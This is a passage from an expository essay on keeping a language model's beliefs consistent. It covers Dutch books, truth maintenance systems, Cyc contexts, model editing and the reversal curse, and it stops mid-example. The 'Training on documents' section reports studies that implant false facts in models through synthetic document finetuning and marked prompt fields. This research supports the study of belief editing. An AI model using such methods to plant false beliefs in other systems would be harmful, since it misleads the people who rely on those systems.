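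The closed-world assumption, which treats any missing fact as false, would suit a model's weights even less. If the weights held no record of a person's marriage, the assumption would imply that the person never married. It does work for complete lists, since a country missing from a full list of the European Union's founding members was not a founding member. Motik and colleagues propose that designers declare which rules check data and which infer new facts. The designers of a belief store could do the same, and also declare which of its lists are complete.

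A system can even treat a contradiction as a missing fact. *A Knowledge-Level View of Consistent Query Answers* (Evangelista, 2004) describes a company whose database in one city gives Jane Smith's social security number as 123, while its database in another gives 456. Each database satisfies the rule that she has only one number, but together they violate it. In Evangelista's approach, the combined system treats it as true that Jane has a number, but treats the number itself as unknown. It answers "yes" when asked whether she has one, and "I don't know" when asked whether it is 123.

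### Degrees of belief and sure losses

Evangelista's system has no reason to prefer either number. Often there is a reason, such as a more reliable source, to believe one answer more strongly. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1.

Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its negation. If credences set the prices at which a person will bet, this person will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. The two bets cost $1.20, and exactly one of them pays:

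| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on its negation | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's degrees of belief permit no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all.

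The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and notes a long debate over whether any version of it works. The betting loss is only a symptom of inconsistent beliefs. Anybody who thinks both prices are fair values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20, whether or not they ever bet. This answers the objection that people can refuse to bet and that a language model has no money to lose. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* suggests that believing P more strongly than "P or Q" is much the same kind of failing as the logical inconsistency of believing P while disbelieving "P or Q".

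Coherent credences follow rules that always hold, such as Pr(not P) = 1 − Pr(P) and Pr(P) ≤ Pr(P or Q). A designer could declare these rules as constraints on a column of credences. The rules don't determine how high a credence must be to count as a belief, or whether the resulting beliefs must be consistent.

### The preface and the lottery

The Lockean thesis is a simple answer to the first of these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines it as the view that a person should believe a proposition if and only if their credence in it is above a certain threshold. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace the idea to John Locke and use the preface and lottery paradoxes to work out how belief relates to credence.

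The preface paradox concerns the author of a careful book. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each.

1. A credence of 0.99 is high enough for belief, so the author should believe each claim.
2. A person who should believe each of several claims should also believe that all of them are true.
3. So the author should believe that the whole book is true.
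4. But the probability that all 100 claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author should therefore believe that the book contains an error, as many prefaces admit.
5. A rational person's beliefs are consistent.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so we must reject at least one premise. Even without step 3, the author believes 101 things that can't all be true: the 100 claims and the statement that at least one of them is false. As with the ten people in nine cities, dropping any one of these beliefs would leave a consistent set.

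Step 4 assumes that a 63% chance of an error is enough to believe that the book contains one. A 90% threshold would rule out this step for this book, but not for a book with 230 such claims, which has a 90% chance of containing an error.

The lottery paradox leads to a similar contradiction. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A person whose threshold for belief is 0.99 will believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold below 1.

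Some philosophers keep the requirement that beliefs be consistent and deny that high probability is enough for belief. On one such view, the lottery player should believe only that each ticket will *probably* lose, because the evidence is merely statistical. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* lists merely statistical evidence, along with the two paradoxes, as a challenge to the thesis.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, from which Dies and colleagues developed their graded measure, also gives a reason to withhold belief. It requires the probability of a belief to stay above the threshold given anything the person doesn't disbelieve. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, but this falls to 0.5 given that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. But the same requirement can also rule out the author's beliefs. The probability of the book's first claim falls to just under 0.5 given that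 at least one of the first two claims is false. An author who leaves this possibility open for every pair of claims would have to stop believing all of them, despite being 99% sure of each.

Other philosophers reject premise 2 and replace consistency with coherence. The author's credences, 0.99 for each claim and 0.37 for all of them together, are coherent, so on this view nothing is wrong with them.

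A store of high-credence beliefs can still strictly enforce rules that relate only a few facts, as most database rules do, without requiring a million beliefs to be true together. At least one claim in an inconsistent set must be false, so the claims' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If a person has a credence above 0.99 in each of n claims, those probabilities add up to less than 0.01n. An inconsistent set of such beliefs must therefore have more than 100 members, so two or three of them can never contradict each other.

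That seems the better policy for a large store such as GPTKB 2.0, which is bound to contain some false facts. Adding a statement that some of its contents are false would make them inconsistent, but leaving it out wouldn't make them more accurate.

### Do models' probabilities obey the rules?

In 2026, several groups tested whether language models' probabilities are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 events, and each question went to a separate session. A program then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit,

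max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Someone betting at these odds could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents by buying a bet on each narrow range and selling one on the wide range, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins.

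The average profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, fell in between. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its answers less coherent, and the worst remarks increased the profit about tenfold. Randomness explained little, since 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to zero. The model could evidently satisfy the rules when it was given the related questions together, but separate sessions share no record to check an answer against.

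*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for three simpler Dutch books. They arise when a model gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, when it gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, or when its probabilities for an event and its complement don't add up to 1. The paper treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no finding because anyone who finds one can multiply the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar can compare the profits from different Dutch books only because they cap the total stake.

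Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether models' probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did *not* apply. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed that total by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the average error was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token. The token probabilities leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas the written probabilities erred mostly towards "yes". Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the method of measurement. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary statements added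 up to almost exactly 1.

When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When they asked it to choose among the labels, the format forced the probabilities to add up to 1. This constraint is close to what a schema does, but it applies only within that format. The probabilities for the same label still differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

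Coherence also differs from calibration, which requires that claims given a probability of 70% turn out true 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. They tested a Qwen model on two-step questions, measuring its confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. Supplying the correct answer to the first step should not make a question harder, yet it lowered the model's confidence on 31% of questions. This could mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent, or that agreement among samples is a poor measure of them.

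The model looked better when Matta and colleagues had it state its confidence, with violations on only 4.9% of questions, but this was because it was nearly certain of everything. On another set of questions, its stated confidences in rival answers should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

Coherent probabilities can still be useless or false. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their checks by always giving each of the three labels a probability of one third. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

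### Storing rival conclusions

A belief store can keep several possible answers instead of choosing one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions) whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent stores only the conclusion that the service has failed, it will avoid the service and never see evidence to the contrary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, can also store the possibility that the service is temporarily limiting requests. It gives each new conclusion a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 and shows the agent each conclusion with its confidence.

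Evidence of strength Δ raises a conclusion's confidence from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence of strength 0.5, for example, raises 0.7 to 0.85. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the system lowers the confidence to 0.25 and archives the old value.

These confidences aren't coherent credences, since two rivals can both start at 0.7. If the numbers were betting prices, that would permit a Dutch book. Liao and colleagues chose not to make them add up to 1 so that a conclusion doesn't lose confidence just because it has more rivals. They describe the numbers as scores for ranking rather than calibrated probabilities. The formula also treats all evidence as independent, so five copies of the same report, each with a strength of 0.5, would raise a confidence of 0.7 to the maximum.

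The method still seems to help. In a text game about household tasks, BeliefMem completed about 59% of the tasks, compared with 54% for the next best memory system and 29% for a version of BeliefMem that stored single conclusions. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory with single conclusions did. Keeping the alternatives may matter more than getting the numbers right. (Other systems put weights on the rules and leave the choice to a solver.)

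Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, at first used numbers for how likely statements were, then mostly abandoned them. In *CYC* (1995), Lenat explains that people end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc came to treat most statements as true by default and to compare the arguments for and against a conclusion. Where likelihood mattered, its staff could add a statement that one claim was less likely than another.

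### Claims that are true only in a context

Any test of consistency has to decide which answers belong together. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving a model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its probabilities within that role, since answers in different roles may not need to agree. Ordinary claims also depend on context, and two that seem to conflict may both be true:

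| Apparent conflict | Missing context | Rule with the context added |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas lives in Lisbon; Tomas lives in Oslo | Date | One home city per person and date |
| Pigs can talk; pigs can't talk | *Animal Farm* or the real world | One answer per species and setting |
| The firm sells data; the firm doesn't sell data | Legal definition of "sell" | One answer per practice and definition |

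A database can store the context in an extra column, and the functional dependency then holds again. For time, some databases record both when a fact was true and when somebody entered it. But a designer has to know in advance which columns a claim will need, and common-sense claims depend on too many kinds of context to anticipate them all.

Cyc's developers ran into this problem. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, reports that by 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, which no longer fitted into one "flat" world. The team divided them among hundreds of contexts, later thousands, called microtheories, each containing a set of statements and the assumptions they share. According to the overview *Microtheories*, each one is internally consistent, but different ones can hold incompatible facts. For example, one can have the rule that people can usually see each other's noses,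 while another, for total darkness, has the rule that nobody can see anything.

A claim can move between contexts only if its assumptions go with it. If P is true in context C1 because of an assumption A that context C2 doesn't share, Cyc must import it into C2 as

A ⇒ P.

Lenat gives the example of the Heaven's Gate cult, which believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In the context of the cult's beliefs, this claim is true. In the context of a *New York Times* editorial, it has to be restated as "If the cult's beliefs are right, then a UFO is hiding behind the comet." The claim "almost everyone over 30 has a wife" might hold in a context about infantry combat that assumes all the people are men. Outside that context, it has to be restated as a claim about male infantry soldiers.

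A more specific context inherits claims from a more general one unless it overrides them. Foxvog, a former ontologist at Cyc's developer, explains that the context of a novel can include general science and add facts that are true only in the story. The context of a vampire novel can therefore include nearly all of ordinary physics without anyone re-entering it.

Importing claims from one context into another took so much computation that Cyc allowed only trivial cases, and relevant facts in different contexts sometimes failed to combine. Staff also had to choose a context for every new statement. A careless choice led to wrong answers, but people who avoided choosing created a few enormous contexts. They also couldn't list every assumption. Even "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" assumes that the person isn't a baby, has a free hand and isn't facing a hurricane. In response, Lenat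 proposed locating each claim along 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic.

Language models could now do much of this sorting, since they can often identify sentences that come from a novel or depend on a legal definition. Their mistakes would have the same effects as mistakes by Cyc's staff, and would resemble the confusion over Eliza Hamilton in the GPT-4.1 audit.

Contexts can also hide real contradictions. A system that is allowed to open a new context whenever two claims conflict will never break a rule, because it can give Ana one birth year in one context and a different year in another. To prevent this, the system should have to name an assumption that differs between the contexts and explains why both claims are true. For example, darkness explains why nobody can see a nose, but no change of date or legal definition explains why Ana would have two birth years.

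## Referential integrity and the consequences of changing a belief

Ana's birth year never changes, but her employer, home and marital status can, and other beliefs may depend on them. If Harbour Press closes, we have to work out what else is no longer true. The foreign key, a rule built into databases, handles part of this problem, but it covers less than the term "referential integrity" suggests.

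### Deleting an employer

The employer_id column is a foreign key into the employers table. The database checks it when somebody enters or changes a reference, and again when somebody deletes or renumbers the row that a reference points to. Suppose a clerk deletes row E1, Harbour Press, while Ana and Tomas still have E1 in their rows. The result depends on the action that the designer declared for this foreign key:

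| Action | Harbour Press | Ana's and Tomas's rows |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | Stays, and the clerk gets an error | No change |
| CASCADE | Disappears | Disappear too |
| SET NULL | Disappears | Stay, with an empty employer_id |

IBM's help page *Add Foreign Key* also lists NO ACTION, which produces the same error as RESTRICT but checks later, after the other foreign keys have taken effect. This can change the result. If deleting Lisbon cascades to its employers and its residents, RESTRICT blocks the deletion because Ana and Tomas are still recorded at Harbour Press, while NO ACTION allows it because their records are gone by the time of the check.

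All three actions in the table preserve referential integrity, but they suit different events. CASCADE would delete Ana's birth year, which never depended on her job. SET NULL fits a closure better, although the empty cell could then mean either that Ana is unemployed or that nobody has entered her new job. The designer has to choose an action without knowing why somebody will later delete the row.

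### Valid references, false conclusions

A foreign key guarantees only that the row it points to exists, not that conclusions drawn from that row are still right. Suppose Claire lives in Lyon and works for a firm there, and her row lists her commute as 20 minutes. The firm then moves to Paris, and a clerk updates its city_id. Every reference is still valid, because Claire's employer_id matches the firm and the firm's city_id matches Paris, but the 20-minute commute is now false.

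A CHECK constraint on Claire's row wouldn't help. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a CHECK can't guarantee a condition that involves other rows, because those rows may change later. An assertion that nobody commutes between two cities in under half an hour would catch the conflict, but it couldn't supply the new commute. The designer could also drop the commute column and have the database compute the commute from the two addresses whenever somebody asks for it, but this wouldn't work for the many conclusions that have no formula.

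The underlying difficulty is that a reference connects a row to the thing it mentions, not to the justification for the beliefs stored in it. Claire's row refers to her employer, but the birth year in that row doesn't depend on the employer. Her commute does depend on the office's location, but nothing in the schema records that somebody worked out the commute from that location.

### Storing the reasons

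In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores justifications and uses them to update a set of beliefs. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how it works. A separate program, the problem solver, draws conclusions and reports each one to the system with its justification. Doyle's system gives every statement a node, which is either *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed). A statement and its negation can both be out, so out doesn't mean false.

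Each justification has two lists. It is valid when every node on its inlist is in and every node on its outlist is out. A node is in if it has at least one valid justification. The outlist makes defaults possible. For example, "Ana speaks Portuguese" could have two independent justifications:

1. Ana works for Harbour Press (inlist), and there is no reason to think that she works on its English-language books (outlist).
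2. Ana went to school in Lisbon (inlist).

The system picks one valid justification as the node's current support. Suppose it picks the first, and then Ana leaves the firm:

| Event | Works for Harbour Press | School in Lisbon | Speaks Portuguese | Current support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in | in | in | Her job |
| Ana leaves the firm | out | in | in | Her schooling |
| The school record proves to be about the other Ana Duarte | out | out | out | None |

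A belief needs only one of its justifications, so this one survives the loss of one support and is given up only when it loses both. If it were a row with foreign keys to an employment record and a school record, both set to CASCADE, deleting either record would delete the belief, because a row needs all the rows it refers to.

A designer can get closer by giving each justification its own row. CASCADE then handles justifications correctly, because each one needs all of its premises. A belief should be deleted when its last justification is deleted, but no foreign-key action does that. Requiring every belief to have at least one justification wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a system believes Ana is on a list of translators because it believes she speaks Portuguese, and its only remaining reason to believe she speaks Portuguese is that she's on the list. Each belief still has a justification,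 but that justification depends entirely on the other belief. Doyle's system rules out such circles by requiring well-founded support.

Contradictions trigger a further procedure. The system traces the justifications back to the defaults that led to the contradiction, chooses one as the culprit, and adds a reason to believe something on its outlist. If the culprit were the default about Harbour Press staff, the system would conclude that Ana works on the English-language books. (Choosing which belief to give up is a problem of its own.)

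If a truth maintenance system had recorded "Claire lives in Lyon" and "the office is in Lyon" as the justification for a belief about Claire's commute, it would retract that belief when the firm moved. It couldn't work out the new commute, because it treats statements as symbols without internal structure and leaves all inference to the problem solver. It also can't retract a conclusion when a premise fails if the problem solver never reported that premise.

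### Storing sets of assumptions

Doyle's system maintains a single consistent set of beliefs. De Kleer found this too restrictive for tasks such as finding the fault in an electronic circuit, where the program has to compare several incompatible explanations. His assumption-based version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. He calls such a set an environment. Take four assumptions about Ana:

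- *J*: the employment record is right.
- *H*: people who work at Harbour Press speak Portuguese.
- *L*: the Lisbon school record is about this Ana.
- *O*: the Oslo school record is about this Ana.

The labels are then:

| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana speaks Portuguese | {J, H}, {L} |
| Ana speaks Norwegian | {O} |
| Ana can translate between the two | {J, H, O}, {L, O} |

The third label combines each environment in the first with the one in the second. Labels contain only minimal environments, and L is enough by itself, so {L, H} doesn't appear in the first label. To find out which beliefs remain without J, a program ignores every environment that contains J. Both beliefs that used J survive because {L} and {L, O} are still there, and the program doesn't have to redo any inference.

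Suppose both school records cover the same years, so that L and O can't both be true. De Kleer's system records {L, O} as a "nogood" and removes it from every label. The label for the belief that Ana can translate keeps only {J, H, O}. The other two labels don't change, because neither belief needs L and O together. Doyle's system would have to remove one of the school records before continuing. De Kleer's can work out what follows from each record, and the contradiction affects only beliefs that depend on both.

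A drawback of de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system is its larger space of possibilities. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, or more than a billion for 30 assumptions. De Kleer recommends his system for tasks that call for many solutions and conventional systems for tasks that need only one.

### Editing one fact in a model's weights

Neither system would work on a language model's weights, which contain no list of justifications. Researchers can still change what a model says about one fact, then ask it questions to find out what else changed. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), such an edit in practice replaces the old answer to a prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", with a new one. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a much wider aim, that an updated fact should carry through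 to every answer that depends on it.

ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes a single matrix of weights. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches this matrix W when the model reads "Ana Duarte", and let v be an output that would make the model name Eva as her spouse. ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1.

So W′k = v, as intended. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk)(uᵀx), so ROME chooses a u that keeps this change small for typical inputs. Its successor, MEMIT, makes many edits at once across several layers. A later method, AlphaEdit, requires the change to be zero for a sample of inputs that represent facts to preserve. None of these formulas has a term for the edit's consequences, such as Eva being married to Ana.

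RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2023 with about 5,000 edits, tests six kinds of related question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods which changed the weights got fewer than half of the ripple effects right, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. *SUIT* (2025) introduces another editing method and compares it with two of these on 100 edits about well-known entities. The example questions suppose an edit that makes Eva Ana's spouse:

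| What the test covers | Example question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Eva's spouse? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Compositionality I | Where was Ana's spouse born? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Compositionality II | Who is married to the author of Ana's book? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | Who is A. Duarte's spouse? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Who else has Ana been married to? | 7% | 100% | 100% |
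| Relation specificity | When was Ana born? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

(In the third question, the model would see only the book's title, not Ana's name.)

The newer methods handle aliases and preservation well, but they rarely carry an edit through to even a simple logical consequence, such as who the new spouse is married to. The percentages are also less comparable than they look. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores only successful edits, so a method that succeeds only on easy edits is tested on easier cases.

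### Reversed questions

A database can answer questions in both directions from one row. A query can look up Ana's spouse, or it can search the spouse_id column for Tomas's number and find Ana. Language models often can't do this with facts they learned in training, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. The reversal curse doesn't affect facts in the prompt in the same way.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. In their simplest test, models learned facts about 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. Most facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but 200 appeared in only one direction. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the reverse of those 200 facts was near 0%.

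Training that hides parts of a sentence and has the model restore them worked much better. It raised accuracy to nearly 100% on the simplest test. On a set of facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy was 86% for BERT, which reads text in both directions, and 45% for Gemma 3 4B. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% again. The models evidently had to be trained to predict that name and didn't derive the reversed fact from the original.

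The models' internal activity also supports this conclusion. It differed greatly between a fact and its reverse, and a simple classifier had trouble telling such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link. If so, the models resemble a table that stores each marriage twice without a rule that the two rows must agree. That would also help explain why GPT-4.1 so rarely supplied the reverse fact for a marriage when Ghosh and colleagues audited its facts.

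A test of reversal needs a correct inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always produce a valid statement. For example, "Lisbon is a city" doesn't imply that every city is Lisbon.

### Questions that take two steps

Suppose an edit makes somebody a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, a model has to get from the person to Japan and from Japan to its head of state. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this with 213 questions in which the edited fact is the first step and the final answer is something the model already knew. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning.

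Both steps usually worked alone. After an edit, models repeated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. Together the steps often failed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where the last two columns give the share of other facts that the model had right before the edit and still had right afterwards:

| Method | Two-step questions | Same relation, other people | Unrelated facts |
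|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE, which adds practice questions | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The unedited model answered 54% of the corresponding questions about its original facts, so fine-tuning left the new fact much less usable than an old one.

Shi traced the problem to where the model stores the new fact. While answering, a model forms an internal state for "the country she is a citizen of", and the middle layers use it to look up the head of state. After fine-tuning, the model names the new country when asked directly, but in 62% of cases this internal state was still closer to the old country. When Shi replaced it with the state the original model forms when it reads the new country's name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.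 So the head-of-state lookup still worked, but it had been starting from the wrong country.

LEGIBLE makes this correction part of training, by minimising

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the text. L_read measures how far the internal state for her country is from the state for Japan, and L_keep measures how far the states for three other people's countries have moved. The constant w weights the two extra terms.

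The method worked on both larger and smaller models, reaching 78% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 38% for fine-tuning. But even LEGIBLE damaged about a third of the model's correct facts about the same relation for other people, whereas changing Ana's employer in a database can't alter Claire's.

AlphaEdit shows the opposite pattern. In Shi's tests it preserved 93% to 99% of other facts and did about as well on two-step questions as the models did with unedited facts. But its accuracy was between 2% and 12% when the question didn't name the subject of the edit and the model had to identify that person first. This probably explains the row of zeros for compositionality II. The edit takes effect when the model reads "Ana Duarte", and a question about the author of her book doesn't include her name.

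These models are small by current standards, and they were not allowed to write out their reasoning. Since they can do each step separately, a model that first writes "Japan" should do much better.

### Training on documents

Editing methods insert a single sentence, while in *synthetic document finetuning* researchers train a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

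Slocum and colleagues tested each fact indirectly, asking for code to run a smart oven, the safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The prompts and the documents usually led the model to use the false fact in its answers, but AlphaEdit didn't. They then challenged the model, for instance by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted beliefs often collapsed, but most of those implanted with documents survived.

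Training was less effective at instilling belief in implausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. The model didn't treat the law as true across tasks, so by the working definition it didn't fully believe the law.

How far the implanted beliefs spread by inference is uncertain. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the claim is true, including some of its implications. The model may therefore have read some of the conclusions it later seemed to draw. CaKE has a similar weakness, since Shi found that it helped only on questions whose answers were already in its training text. (Some researchers train on logical consequences deliberately.)

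Training on synthetic documents requires a separate run for each set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) instead trained one model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. Qwen3-8B was trained on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact, and then tested on new facts. The share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. On questions about causes and on rough estimates, this model performed almost as well as models trained on documents about the particular fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back.

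The original model scored 9% partly because it often followed the facts but added that they came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A belief store, by contrast, needs the model to say which facts it used, since somebody who later withdraws a fact has to know which answers relied on it. Like a store, the method lets people remove a fact by deleting a line of text. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, whereas the model with the marked field kept most of this ability.

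### When the consequences are unclear

All these tests require knowing which answers an edit should change. Hase and colleagues object that often nobody knows this. If a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Many simple edits have the same problem. The edit "the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street" doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead. The right response also depends on background beliefs, so two systems can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

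Benchmarks make the problem harder by leaving out context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or explanation, so the model has no information about whether somebody moved the tower, built a copy or made a mistake. Claire's commute is also unclear without context. When her firm moves to Paris, she might take the train from Lyon, move house, work from home or resign.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, reply that an edit should specify which old beliefs stay fixed. They call these beliefs the deduction anchor. Let K be everything the system believed before the edit, E the new information and A the anchor, and let B(X) be everything that follows from X. The edit removes D, the old beliefs that contradict something in B(A ∪ E), and leaves the system with

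K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E).

Suppose the new information is that two cities in different countries are close together, and that nearby cities are normally in the same country. If the anchor includes the first city's country, the second city's country has to change, and vice versa. If it includes both, the beliefs contradict each other. If it includes neither, nothing follows about either country. When Liu and colleagues put edits like this in a prompt, models became less certain about which country a city was in.

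Their remedy is to describe an event instead of a bare fact. A news report that a footballer has signed for a new club makes it fairly clear what has changed and what hasn't. Llama 2 7B answered related questions with more certainty when given such descriptions. Their benchmark also includes questions that the event doesn't answer, for which the correct response is "I don't know". The long descriptions Slocum and colleagues used serve a similar purpose. For example, a description of gravity following an inverse cube law can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

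Specifying an anchor doesn't make it the right one. GPT-3.5 wrote the events for Liu and colleagues' benchmark, so in effect it set the anchors. For extreme edits, there may be no sensible anchor. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, including whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

However, the objection doesn't apply to many of the failures. If one person becomes a Japanese citizen, Japan's head of state stays the same, so the two-step question has a definite answer. Likewise, if Ana is married to Eva, Eva is married to Ana. Hase and colleagues also avoided the problem in a test where they trained models from scratch on artificial text, for which they could calculate exactly how each probability should change after an edit. The edited models' probabilities still differed from the correct ones.

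### Recording dependencies or discovering them

A belief store can record a dependency when the system itself draws the conclusion. If a program computes Claire's commute from two stored addresses, it can save both addresses as the justification. The store can also record the source of a fact that a program extracts from a document, or the premises of a conclusion that a model reaches from facts in its prompt, provided that the model used only those facts. When a premise changes, the store can find every conclusion that was based on it and check whether another justification remains. MemTX, a memory system for AI agents, repairs dependent conclusions in a cascade. If the consequences are unclear, the store can mark the old conclusion as unsupported without replacing it.

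Facts that come straight from a model's weights have no such record. If a model outputs only that Claire's commute is 20 minutes, the store can record which model produced the answer and when, but not what the answer depended on. The model can generate an explanation, but Sutradhar and Roger note that stated reasoning might not reflect what produced the answer.

To discover the dependencies, researchers would have to change one belief at a time and see which others change. One of Shi's edits takes about 11 seconds on a single processor, so editing a million beliefs would take about 127 days. Measuring the effects would take up to a trillion questions. The results would be hard to interpret, because edits also disturb facts that don't depend on the edited belief.

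Such a search would also miss beliefs with more than one support. Suppose a model's beliefs about Ana's job and her schooling are each enough to make it say that she speaks Portuguese. Removing either belief alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that changes one belief at a time would suggest that the answer depends on neither. Testing every pair of beliefs would take about 174,000 years at 11 seconds a pair. Doyle's system would already have recorded both justifications.

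## Repairing a set of facts that breaks its rules

A database can refuse changes that break its rules, but that doesn't resolve conflicts between facts it already holds, such as those created when two firms merge their customer records. A belief store filled with a language model's answers has the same problem from the start.

In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) proposed a way to get reliable answers from a database that breaks its rules without removing the conflicts. Their later paper, *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, lists reasons to leave the data alone. People may lack permission to change it or have no other source, and there may be several ways to restore consistency.

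### Ann in Paris and in Lyon

Here is a table with the rule that each person has one city:

| name | city |
|---|---|
| Ann | Paris |
| Ann | Lyon |
| Bob | Nice |

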